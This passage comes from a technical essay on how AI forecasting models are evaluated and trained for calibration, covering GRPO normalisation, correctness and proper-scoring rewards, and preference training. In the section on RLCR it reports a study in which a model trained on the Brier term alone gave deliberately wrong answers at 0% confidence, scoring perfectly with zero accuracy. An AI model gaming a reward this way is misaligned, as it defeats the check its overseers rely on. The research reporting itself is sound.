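Only the second of the two market-following agents has substantially lower resolution than the market, although Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write that both do. The first agent's resolution is slightly higher than the market's, at 0.0585 against 0.0581. With 350 questions, a resolution of about 0.06 has a standard error of about 0.011, so a single run of this size can't reliably identify an agent that follows the price with a little noise.

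### Strong arguments with weak probabilities

FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, asked expert forecasters to audit 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, describes four of them. In three, the agent found a good argument that the event would happen and then gave it a low probability:

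- **New York turnout.** The question was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in the 2025 mayoral election. The agent multiplied the primary turnout of 1.1 million by a historical ratio of 1.22, which gave 1.34 million. It called the ratio unstable and answered 25%. More than two million people voted.
- **A UN ceasefire resolution.** The agent predicted that the United States might sponsor a resolution endorsing its own peace plan and cited a precedent, but answered 8%. The Security Council adopted such a resolution.
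- **Talks between the United States and Venezuela.** The agent noted that escalation can itself create pressure to negotiate, then answered 10%. Trump telephoned Maduro before the deadline.

The fourth case, unlike the others, is an example of overconfidence. The agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value by the end of the year, but the peso lost about 5%. The agent had written seven paragraphs about depreciation and one bullet point about the election result that prevented a larger fall.

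The evidence in the New York case was also weaker than the outcome suggests. The estimate of 1.34 million was only 3% above the threshold. If the ratio typically varies by 10% from one election to another, that estimate supports a probability of about 62%. The agent's forecast of 25% was still too low given its own evidence.

FutureSearch selected all these cases because the forecasts turned out badly. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent gives a probability of 10% to each of 1,000 events. About 100 of them will happen, and those 100 forecasts will be among its worst. In many of them, auditors would find a passage on how the event might happen, because a careful forecaster considers that before giving it a low probability. So the audit shows that an agent can state a probability that doesn't match its reasoning, but not how often this happens. To estimate that, the auditors would have to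 read a random sample of forecasts, including those that scored well.

The same scepticism can be correct. In its notes on Claude Opus 5, a newer model, FutureSearch attributes most of the wins it examined to correctly sceptical "no" answers on questions with deadlines. If most such events don't happen by their deadlines, a model that habitually answers "no" will win more often than it loses, but it will be less useful for spotting the exceptions.

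The earlier models in the 2024 remark reportedly avoided going below 5%, which would pull forecasts of unlikely events upwards. In the three low forecasts, the Opus agent seems instead to have moved its answers down, towards "nothing will happen". Schwarz found this pattern in Opus 4.6 but could not rule it out in agents based on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Distributions behind a single threshold

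A yes-or-no question about a quantity tests only one point of a forecast. Suppose one forecaster expects a monthly case count of 110, with a standard deviation of 19, and another expects 200, with a standard deviation of 190. If both use normal distributions, each gives about a 70% chance that the count will exceed 100. If the count turns out to be 300, both get a Brier score of 0.09, but the outcome is ten standard deviations above the first forecaster's expectation and half a standard deviation above the second's.

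Researchers reported in 2026 that, on some series that grow over time, stronger models gave worse forecasts of the whole distribution than weaker models did, and that scores based on a single threshold did not show the decline. This problem differs from giving every question the same probability, but an evaluator who looks only at yes-or-no scores could miss either.

FutureEval asks for whole distributions on numeric questions, and in spring 2026 the bots beat the professionals on these by an average of 3.47 points. With only 27 such questions, this is weak evidence of an advantage. Metaculus's software also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's permitted range, so the bots' worst distributions don't count against them.

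### Which forms are documented

The best-documented fault in forecasts of real events is dependence on a market price. ForecastBench measured this by giving models the same questions with and without the price. This dependence can make a model appear to have high resolution when most of that resolution comes from the price. It is unclear how far this applies to the systems now at the top of the leaderboard, because outside developers don't publish their prompts and ForecastBench has no matched runs for these systems.

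Opus 4.6 has hedged against its own reasoning in some documented forecasts, but how often it does this is unknown. Current systems are only suspected of generally shading their forecasts towards the base rate, or towards "no", and of avoiding probabilities below 5%.

No published result shows a leading system in 2026 giving every question the same probability, and this is very unlikely because leading systems have competed closely with professional forecasters. It is more plausible for weaker models such as Qwen2.5-32B, which scored close to a constant forecast on the Polymarket questions.

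Clustering on a few round numbers is well documented when models rate their confidence in answers to test questions, but not when they forecast in these tournaments. It would be the easiest suspected form of the fault to check, because FutureEval and ForecastBench have already released the forecasts.

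## Training that pays for the right answer

Some training methods push a model towards overconfident forecasts like forecaster E's because they give the highest rewards when the model commits to an answer. A decisive objective is a training objective that rewards a model for committing to the right answer but not for stating that answer's probability accurately.

The simplest example pays the model the probability it gave to what happened, which is p if the event happens and 1 − p if it doesn't. If the event's true chance is q, the expected reward is

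qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p.

This is linear in p, so the best forecast is 100% if q is above one half and 0% if q is below it. For an event with a 60% chance, stating 100% earns 0.60 on average, while stating 60% earns only 0.52. The Brier score favors the 60% forecast, with an expected loss of 0.24 compared with 0.40 for stating 100%. The linear reward is one minus the absolute error, the improper score from the first section.

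The better-informed version of C gives a probability of 10% on 120 questions, 40% on another 40 questions and 80% on the last 40. Its linear reward would be highest if it instead answered 0% on the first two groups and 100% on the third.

| | Honest forecasts | Forecasts that maximise the linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| Values used | 10%, 40%, 80% | 0%, 100% |
| Average linear reward | 0.732 | 0.820 |
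| Variance of forecasts | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Resolution | 0.076 | 0.0625 |
| Brier score | 0.134 | 0.180 |

The variance of the forecasts more than doubles, but resolution falls because the questions at 10% and 40% now share a forecast. Resolution can even fall to zero. If a forecaster believes 20% on half the questions and 40% on the other half, it maximises the linear reward by answering 0% to every question. An objective that rewards decisiveness can therefore produce forecasts at both extremes or a single constant forecast, depending on whether the model's beliefs fall on both sides of 50%. A constant forecast is more likely on question sets where most events don't happen.

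The same formula can arise without anyone choosing it. Suppose a model answers only yes or no, and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it answers yes in a share p of its rollouts, its average reward is again qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). Training then drives that share towards 0 or 1, so an evaluator can no longer use it as a forecast. Developers commonly use correctness rewards to train models on mathematics and programming, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

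Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove that under a correctness reward at least one optimal model puts all its probability on a single response. They claim that every optimal model does this, but if the correct answer can be worded in two ways, a model that alternates between them also gets the full reward. The claim is safer for an uncertain yes-or-no event, because unless the chance is exactly 50%, one answer is more likely to be right and the model maximizes its expected reward by always giving it.

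### How GRPO makes a proper reward decisive

Paying by the Brier score ought to solve the problem, but a detail of the training algorithm can bring it back. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training models to reason, compares several rollouts on the same question:

1. The model answers the question several times, and each rollout receives a reward.
2. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward.
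3. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the rollout's "advantage".
4. It adjusts the model to make rollouts with positive advantages more likely and rollouts with negative advantages less likely.

The division in step 3 causes the problem. Suppose an event has a 60% chance and the model produces two rollouts that predict 58% and 62%. Their average is right, so training should not push the average up or down. The reward is the negative Brier score, so higher is better.

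| | Event happens (60% chance) | Event doesn't happen (40% chance) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for stating 58% | −0.1764 | −0.3364 | −0.2404 |
| Reward for stating 62% | −0.1444 | −0.3844 | −0.2404 |
| Advantage of 62%, without division | +0.016 | −0.024 | 0 |
| Advantage of 62%, with division | +1 | −1 | +0.2 |

Without the division, the higher forecast gains a little more often than it loses, but each loss is a little larger than each gain, so the two effects cancel. The division makes every gain and loss equal to 1. The update then depends only on which rollout was closer to the outcome, and the higher one is closer 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes the model's forecast above 60%, although 60% is correct.

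For the general case, let p̄ be the group's average forecast, s the standard deviation of its forecasts, and dᵢ the difference between rollout i's forecast and p̄, and assume these differences are small. If the event happens, the reward rises with the forecast at slope g₁, so rollout i's reward exceeds the average by about g₁dᵢ, and the standard deviation of the rewards is about g₁s. If the event doesn't happen, the reward falls at slope g₀, and the corresponding values are about −g₀dᵢ and g₀s.

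Without the division, the expected advantage is

[qg₁ − (1 − q)g₀] × dᵢ.

For the Brier reward, g₁ = 2(1 − p̄) and g₀ = 2p̄, so this equals 2(q − p̄)dᵢ. The push vanishes when the average forecast equals the true chance. With the division, the slopes cancel, leaving

q × dᵢ/s − (1 − q) × dᵢ/s = (2q − 1) × dᵢ/s.

The push on the forecast is now proportional to 2q − 1, the slope of the linear reward. It doesn't depend on p̄, so it doesn't stop when the forecast is right. A scoring rule is proper because of its slopes g₁ and g₀, and the division removes them. The same happens with the log score or any other reward that rises smoothly with the probability given to the outcome.

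Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, reach a more general formula for large groups. In the notation used here, the expected advantage of stating p is approximately

q[R₁(p) − μ₁]/(σ₁ + ε) + (1 − q)[R₀(p) − μ₀]/(σ₀ + ε),

where R₁ is the reward if the event happens, μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward over the group, and R₀, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same quantities if it doesn't. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Replacing σ₁ with g₁s and σ₀ with g₀s, and ignoring ε, turns this formula into (2q − 1) × dᵢ/s, so the two derivations agree.

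If the model's forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal, so dividing by them doesn't change the relative weight of the two outcomes. In simulations with a true chance of 70%, Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO's advantages were close to correct for such a model. The more the forecasts concentrate above 50%, the larger σ₀ becomes relative to σ₁, and the less the penalty for overconfidence counts. For both the Brier and log rewards, σ₀/σ₁ is about p̄/(1 − p̄), which is 2.3 at an average forecast of 70% and 19 at 95%.

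### Comparing algorithms on events

Bereket and Leskovec tested GRPO against three algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation. The first was GRPO without that division. The second, RLOO, subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group from each rollout's reward. The third, PPO, trains a separate model to predict the reward and subtracts the prediction. All four used the log score as the reward, so any difference came from the algorithm.

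In the first experiment, the researchers made up 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories and gave each category its own chance of yes, drawn at random between 0% and 100%. A minimal model that used no language learned to pick one of 99 probabilities for each category. After training with GRPO, it predicted 1% for every category whose true chance of yes was below 50% and 99% for every category above 50%.

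The second experiment used real data from human cells in which researchers had turned down individual genes with the gene-editing tool CRISPR and measured what changed. Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, estimated the probability that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. The correct answer was yes for half of the questions, and the test used genes that the model had not seen in training.

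| Algorithm | ECE, made-up questions | AUC, made-up questions | ECE, CRISPR | AUC, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

The fault did not show up in accuracy. When any forecast above 50% is counted as a yes, all four algorithms were right 75% of the time on the made-up questions and 67% or 68% of the time on CRISPR.

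The first experiment closely matches the derivation. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster that uses only 1% and 99% has an ECE of 0.24 and an AUC of 0.75, almost exactly GRPO's results. With the same spread of chances, a forecaster that states every true chance has a forecast variance and a resolution of 0.083. The two-valued forecaster has a variance of 0.24, nearly three times as large, but a resolution of only 0.0625. Its Brier score is 0.245, hardly better than answering 50% throughout. An evaluator who measured only forecast variance would conclude that GRPO had taught the model to discriminate.

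The collapse was less complete on CRISPR. A model with 67% accuracy that gave only 1% and 99% would have an ECE of about 0.32 and an AUC of about 0.67, so Qwen3-4B must have kept some intermediate values. The comparison also shows GRPO at its worst. Bereket and Leskovec used the best checkpoints for the other algorithms, but they evaluated GRPO at the same late stage, long after its score on validation questions had begun to fall, to see where it would end up. A developer who monitored that score would have stopped training earlier and done less damage.

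Bereket and Leskovec also ruled out another possible cause of GRPO's miscalibration. PPO and GRPO both limit how far one update can change the model, and this limit introduces its own bias. On the made-up questions, changing the limit from 0.2 to 0.001 left GRPO's ECE at 0.239 and the other algorithms' at 0.008 or below. For the Brier score, they calculated the bias in GRPO's advantages but trained no model, so the evidence there comes from the algebra and the simulation.

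### Confidence in a model's own answers

Much of the research on correctness rewards is about the probability a model gives to its own answer being right. This differs from forecasting events in two ways that matter here.

A model that thinks an event has a 20% chance can answer no and report 80% confidence. Because the model chooses its answer, its confidence on yes-or-no questions rarely needs to go below 50%. A training objective that rewards decisiveness splits event forecasts between 0% and 100%, but it pushes answer confidence to 100% on every question, which makes that confidence nearly constant.

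Rollouts can also give different answers to the same question, so some may be right and others wrong. The GRPO derivation assumes that all rollouts in a group are scored against the same outcome, as they are when the model forecasts an event. When the model gives its confidence in its own answer, the derivation applies only to groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

Ma and colleagues measured the narrowing of confidence while they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and a correctness reward. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The trained model still got more than half of the problems wrong.

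Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested a remedy that they call RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with it, then a confidence c. Its reward is

correct − (c − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance a of being right, the best confidence is c = a, and the expected reward is then a − a(1 − a) = a². This increases with a, so the model gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right and by reporting its chance honestly.

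Both terms are necessary. Without the first, the expected reward for honest confidence is −a(1 − a), which is as high at a = 0 as at a = 1. Since wrong answers are easy to produce, a model can get the maximum reward by giving them with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, it did this, and its accuracy fell to zero while its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.00. Forecasters of outside events can't fail this way because they don't choose the outcome.

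For the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, following *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. The table gives results on HotpotQA and averages over six other question sets.

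| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score | ECE | AUC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated, after correctness-only training | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's words, same model | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Separate classifier, same model's answers | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
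| Stated, after RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After correctness-only training, the stated confidence was almost constant. A forecaster that always answered 100% about a model with 63% accuracy would have a Brier score of 0.37, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUC of 0.50, which are the numbers in the table. In the histograms, almost every stated confidence was between 0.9 and 1.0. After RLCR, accuracy barely changed, but the stated confidence covered the whole range, with many values between 0.4 and 0.8, and the share of right answers in each bin was close to the stated confidence.

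Although the stated confidence had collapsed, the third row shows that correctness-only training had not destroyed the model's information about which answers were right. The probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. These probabilities were far too high, like E's upper forecasts, but their order was informative.

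The reward affected calibration much more than the prompt did, though part of the collapse could come from how the researchers asked for a confidence. Correctness-only training never required one, so they added a sentence to the model's finished response and let it fill in a number. When they gave this model the same instructions for analysing its uncertainty that the RLCR model received, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

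The model was already overconfident before correctness-only training. It was right 39.7% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.53, which implies an average confidence of about 93%. Training greatly raised its accuracy and removed the little variation in its stated confidence.

### Better calibration without better separation

In Damani and colleagues' main experiment, AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.69 as the histogram widened, so the restored range of probabilities helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy was 62.1%, so always reporting 62.1% would give a Brier score of 0.235. RLCR scored 0.21, a modest improvement that corresponds to a skill of about 0.1.

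Other models gained less. Starting from OLMo-2-7B, RLCR lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09, but AUC rose only from 0.51 to 0.58, and the Brier score of 0.24 was no better than a constant forecast's. Starting from Qwen3-8B, AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.58, and the Brier score of 0.28 was worse than a constant forecast's. Another variant started from the model that had already gone through correctness-only training and used the Brier reward to train only its analysis and confidence. Its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.08, but its AUC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. Judging by these numbers, the model had mostly learned its average accuracy.

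ECE can also make the correctness-only model look well calibrated. The model reported 85% to 100% confidence on every question set, which happened to fit CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions that all the models answered with about 90% accuracy.

Ma and colleagues dispute RLCR's results. They found that it reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on five sets of competition mathematics problems and pushed its stated confidence towards extreme values. GRPO with a correctness reward averaged 60.4% normally and 57.4% when the model also had to state its confidence, so most of the drop to RLCR's 56.5% appeared even without RLCR. The largest drop, from 40.0% to 32.8% on AIME 2024, amounts to about two of its 30 problems.

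The extreme values are a more serious objection, but they still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In Ma and colleagues' own results, RLCR's stated confidence had an average AUC of 0.753, compared with 0.532 after GRPO. If their version of RLCR kept GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, that could have caused some of the extreme values in groups where all answers were right or all were wrong.

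Their alternative trains the reasoning and the confidence with separate rewards. It averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, against 0.139 for RLCR. However, its confidence reward is based on the absolute error from a target that mixes the correctness of the single rollout with the share of right answers in its group. Suppose the two parts have equal weight and 60% of a group's answers are right. The target is then 80% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones. A model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones minimises its average error by stating 80%, not 60%. The reward therefore still pushes stated confidence toward 0% or 100%, although less than one based on single rollouts alone.

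### Why pretrained models can be calibrated

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its loss is the log loss, which is a proper scoring rule. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why this can produce calibrated answers as a by-product. They measure answer confidence by asking a question 50 times, grouping the responses by meaning, and taking the share of the largest group. If 35 of 50 responses amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

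Their argument has three steps:

1. Suppose that a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. It could lower its loss by making every wording of its favourite answer a little less likely in those cases. For a two-way choice, the gain would be about 0.023 in log loss per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help.
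2. Pretraining finds improvements that are easy to learn.
3. This adjustment is easy to learn if the model can tell, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer.

Only the first step has a full proof. For the others, Nakkiran and colleagues prove weaker versions and rely on experiments.

The theory predicts calibration for pretrained models that answer directly, but not for models trained with other objectives or models that reason at length first, since a model that needs to work through a problem can't predict its answer in advance. The results of more than 650 evaluations, covering four model families, two sets of mathematics questions and two sets of factual questions, mostly matched the theory. Nearly all pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, even the small ones. Many models trained further to follow instructions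 were not, and they were typically overconfident.

Comparing three versions of Mistral-7B isolates the effect of the training objective better than comparing model families does. The pretrained version and a version further trained on example responses, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than a third version that then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons between responses. This is only one model family, and the theory allows reinforcement learning to preserve calibration but gives no reason to expect that it will.

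Reasoning before answering worsened calibration even in pretrained models. On school mathematics problems, these models were underconfident because their most common answer was nearly always right but made up much less than 100% of the samples. An evaluator who compares a pretrained model that answers directly with a trained model that reasons first therefore can't attribute the whole difference in calibration to reinforcement learning.

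These findings don't contradict Damani and colleagues, whose pretrained model was badly overconfident. They asked the model to state its confidence as a number, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues counted how often a model gave each answer. Pretraining can calibrate how often a model gives an answer without teaching it to report that frequency.

### Training on comparisons

Preference training distorts probabilities in a different way. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each option a score and assumes that option i beats option j with probability

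scoreᵢ/(scoreᵢ + scoreⱼ).

In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a model's own outcome probabilities as the scores. A truthful judge compared two possible outcomes and picked the one closer to what happened.

An outcome can win comparisons without ever occurring. For example, a ball might roll left half the time and right half the time, but never stop in the middle. When the judge compares "left" with "middle", left wins if the ball went left, and middle wins if it went right, because middle is closer. Middle therefore wins half its comparisons, as do left and right. The Bradley–Terry model fits these results perfectly by giving each outcome a probability of one third.

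The study uses a simulation in which a robot arm pushes a cube past an object it shouldn't touch. The simulation covers 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error, which give the exact probability of each of 12 outcomes. Shi and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B until its probabilities for hazards, such as a collision or a fall, were off by only 2.4 percentage points on new layouts. They then continued training it with comparisons.

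| | True distribution | Before comparisons | After comparisons (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on outcomes that never occur | 0 | 0.8% | 39.0%, 43.1% |
| Entropy (natural units) | 0.526 | 0.539 | 1.425, 1.449 |
| Share of cases with the right most likely outcome | 100% | 95.4% | 94.9%, 93.9% |

Here training made predictions flatter. After training, their entropy was that of about 4.2 equally likely outcomes, compared with 1.7 for the true distribution. These figures measure the spread within a single prediction, not how predictions vary from one push to another.

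More data didn't help, because the objective itself leads to the distorted distribution. Shi and colleagues calculated that distribution before training, and it put 37.9% of the probability on outcomes that never occur. Another loss, which accounts for the judge's rule, left only 0.5% or 0.6% on such outcomes after training on the same comparisons, so the comparisons didn't cause the distortion. In the ball example, this loss would treat a win for "middle" over "left" as evidence that the ball stopped in the middle or went right, which is all the verdict shows.

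The practical damage was mostly to calibration. Before the comparisons, the researchers had set the robot to refuse any push with a hazard probability above 23%. With that limit unchanged, wrongful refusals rose from 1.7% to about 13% of cases, because the model now overstated many hazards. A new limit removed most of the loss, which shows that the model still ranked pushes by risk fairly well. But choosing that limit required the true outcomes, which the comparisons were supposed to replace.

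Four of the 12 outcomes were physically impossible, and all four counted as hazards. When Shi and colleagues excluded them and retrained, about 29 percentage points of probability still moved to outcomes that never occurred, but decisions were only slightly worse on average. They tested one small model with one kind of judge, and they left out the reference model that DPO normally uses to limit how far training can move the probabilities. Their result shows that comparisons can ruin accurate probabilities, but not how much ordinary preference training has affected the forecasts of commercial models.

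## Training that pays by a proper scoring rule

If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, a model trained with a Brier or log reward earns the highest average reward by stating each event's true probability. Training should end there, but the scoring rule doesn't determine how fast it does or whether it stalls first. A model can gain much of the available improvement by moving every answer to the base rate, and the algorithm may do little to improve its forecasts after that.

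### The base rate comes first

Suppose a model starts out like forecaster D, whose ten values are unrelated to the outcomes. Its Brier score on the 200 questions is 0.333. Answering 30% to every question would lower the score to 0.210, and separating the questions as well as forecaster C does would lower it to 0.150. A model can therefore get two-thirds of the full improvement by learning a single number and nothing about any particular question.

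The model can also learn that number quickly, because every question provides evidence about it. Let p̄ be the model's average forecast on a question and q the event's true chance. With a Brier reward, an outcome o pushes the forecast in proportion to o − p̄, which averages q − p̄ and has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)). For the average push over n questions to be twice its standard error, training needs about

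n = 4q(1 − q)/(q − p̄)².

If the model forecasts 40% on questions where 30% of the events happen, n is 84, which is fewer than three batches of 32 questions. If the model's average forecast is right overall but it forecasts 30% for court rulings that go "yes" 40% of the time, training needs 96 court rulings. If court rulings make up 2% of the training set, reaching 96 takes 4,800 questions.

This result is calculated rather than observed. It is pessimistic for a language model, which starts with some information about courts and can apply what it learns from one kind of question to another. But it shows why noisy single outcomes favour a shift shared by all questions.

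### When the rollouts agree

GRPO compares each rollout only with other rollouts on the same question. Let dᵢ be the difference between rollout i's forecast and the group's average p̄, and let s² be the variance of the group's forecasts. With a Brier reward and no division, the exact advantage is

2(o − p̄)dᵢ + (s² − dᵢ²).

The first term moves the forecast towards the outcome. The second term, which doesn't depend on the outcome, raises the advantage of rollouts near the group's average and lowers the advantage of those far from it, so the model's repeated answers become more alike. For example, if an event has a 30% chance and three rollouts say 20%, 30% and 40%, their expected advantages are −0.003, +0.007 and −0.003.

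Making repeated answers agree removes noise but also slows learning. Suppose an update reweights the rollouts in proportion to their advantages, and the forecasts are spread evenly around their average. The average then moves in proportion to 2(o − p̄)s², where o is the outcome, p̄ is the average forecast and s is the standard deviation of the forecasts. If the standard deviation falls from ten percentage points to two, the average moves 25 times less. If all the rollouts give the same forecast, every advantage is zero and the average does not move.

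A model that answers 30% in every rollout of every question gets no training signal, even if half the events have a 10% chance and the other half a 50% chance, because the algorithm never compares rewards across questions. This follows from the algebra, but experiments are needed to show whether training on real events reaches such a point.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a model that chooses among a fixed set of values. Training pushes the model towards a value with a strength equal to the probability of choosing it times the difference between its expected reward and the average reward. Suppose a model gives 95% in 98% of its rollouts and 40% in the rest, and the true chance is 40%. The push towards 40% is about 13 times weaker than it would be if the model used the two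 values equally often. In 85% of groups of eight rollouts, 40% never appears, so the better answer can't be rewarded. The proof assumes that the probabilities for one question can change independently of those for other questions, whereas a network's weights link all its answers. It therefore shows that learning is slow, not that the model is permanently stuck.

### Five proper rewards on news events

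Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with five proper rewards, changing only the reward between runs. They built 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, using 7,076 for training and 965 for testing. For each question, they gave the model summaries of articles published before the forecast date. Each run lasted 200 steps, with eight rollouts per question and no division by the standard deviation.

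Three of the rewards were the log score, the Brier score and the spherical score. The spherical score divides p, the probability given to the actual outcome, by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The other two were beta scores, which give some decision thresholds more weight than others. Beta(2,8) puts 98% of its weight on thresholds below 50%, and Beta(8,8) concentrates its weight around 50%.

In the test set, 28.5% of the questions resolved yes, so a constant forecast at the base rate has a Brier score of 0.285 × 0.715 = 0.204. The table gives each model's skill relative to that constant forecast. The last three columns give the BIN model's estimates of the reductions in the untrained model's Brier score due to lower bias, more information and less noise.

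| Reward | Brier score | Skill | ECE | AUC | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | 9% | 0.110 | 0.725 | | | |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 19% | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Log | 0.1653 | 19% | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 18% | 0.054 | 0.735 | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 18% | 0.045 | 0.737 | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
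| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 15% | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

None of these models collapsed to a constant forecast. Training with the Brier reward lowered the Brier score by 0.021 (95% interval 0.012 to 0.031) and roughly doubled the skill.

Recalibration alone could have achieved much of that improvement, without separating the questions any better. Shifting all the forecasts in a bin by the bin's average error lowers their Brier score by the square of that error. Averaged over the bins, the squared errors are at least the square of the ECE. So recalibrating the untrained model would have lowered its score by at least 0.110² = 0.012, more than half of what training achieved. This figure is slightly too high because it uses the same outcomes to calculate the correction and the score.

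In the BIN estimates, lower bias made the largest contribution under all five rewards, although information contributed almost as much under Beta(8,8). The trained models also gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained model did, as expected if they had learned that most of these events don't happen. Both results fit the argument that learning the base rate is the easy gain, but they don't show that the models made this gain first, because they describe only the finished models.

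AUC rose by less, from 0.725 to between 0.735 and 0.751. The paper tests the changes in Brier score for significance but not the changes in AUC. It includes histograms of the forecasts but no resolution figures or distinct-value counts, so a reader can't tell how many different probabilities each model used. Murphy's identity implies that a model's resolution is at least the margin by which its Brier score beats the constant forecast's. That margin was 0.039 for the Brier-trained model and 0.018 for the untrained model. Miscalibration worsened the untrained model's Brier score by 0.012, and adding this back raises its minimum resolution to 0.030.

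### Repeating the runs

A single training run can be lucky, so Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and log conditions with three random seeds each.

| Average of three runs | Brier score | ECE | Log score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward | 0.1662 | 0.066 | −0.524 | 0.7395 |
| Log reward | 0.1651 | 0.043 | −0.513 | 0.7395 |

The Brier reward lost its small lead in Brier score and its lead in AUC. One of its three runs reached an AUC of 0.752, and the other two stayed at 0.733. Each reward raised AUC by an average of about 0.015 over the untrained model.

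The BIN comparison was more stable. The Brier-trained models still had more information than the log-trained ones, but also more bias and noise. BIN's estimated probability for each difference is over 99.9%, given its assumptions, the single dataset and these six runs.

One model can have more information than another but the same AUC, because noise can hide information, as it did for the forecaster who watched the wrong coin. If noise is hiding information in the Brier-trained model's answers, averaging it away should help that model more than the log-trained one. In the main experiment, taking the median of five answers raised the Brier-trained model's AUC from 0.751 to 0.771 and the log-trained model's from 0.741 to 0.752. This fits the expected pattern, but it comes from one run of each model. A developer might therefore prefer the Brier reward for combining many answers and the log reward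 for using single answers.

Beta(8,8) shows another way a proper reward can leave forecasts poorly separated. Less than half a percent of its weight is on thresholds below 20%. If an event has a 3% chance, stating 15% lowers the expected reward by less than a hundredth as much as it would under a Brier reward with the same total weight. The reward is still proper, because 3% remains the best answer, but it gives the model almost no incentive to distinguish a 3% risk from a 15% one. This may explain why the model trained with it had nearly the same ECE as the untrained model on a set where most answers are no. That model also wrote the longest answers, averaging about 2,700 tokens compared with 360 for the spherical reward, so the five runs didn't use equal amounts of computing.

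Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software generated the questions. The company has a commercial interest in showing that such training works. The study covers only one model, one dataset and one set of training settings that nobody tuned separately for each reward.

### Training on prediction-market questions

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, an earlier study also mostly by researchers at Lightning Rod Labs, shows that removing the division doesn't by itself make training stable. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 Polymarket questions with the Brier score as the reward. The model saw the questions in chronological order, and only once because it would have started to memorise the outcomes on a second pass.

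Removing the division cut the share of forecasts below 10% or above 90% from 39% to 8%, but the model sometimes mixed Chinese and English or produced broken sentences. The researchers then added 100,000 automatically generated questions and penalised gibberish, foreign-language passages and missing explanations. After these changes, 13% of forecasts were extreme, and nonsense was less common but didn't disappear.

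The scores on 1,265 later questions are more informative than these shares:

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
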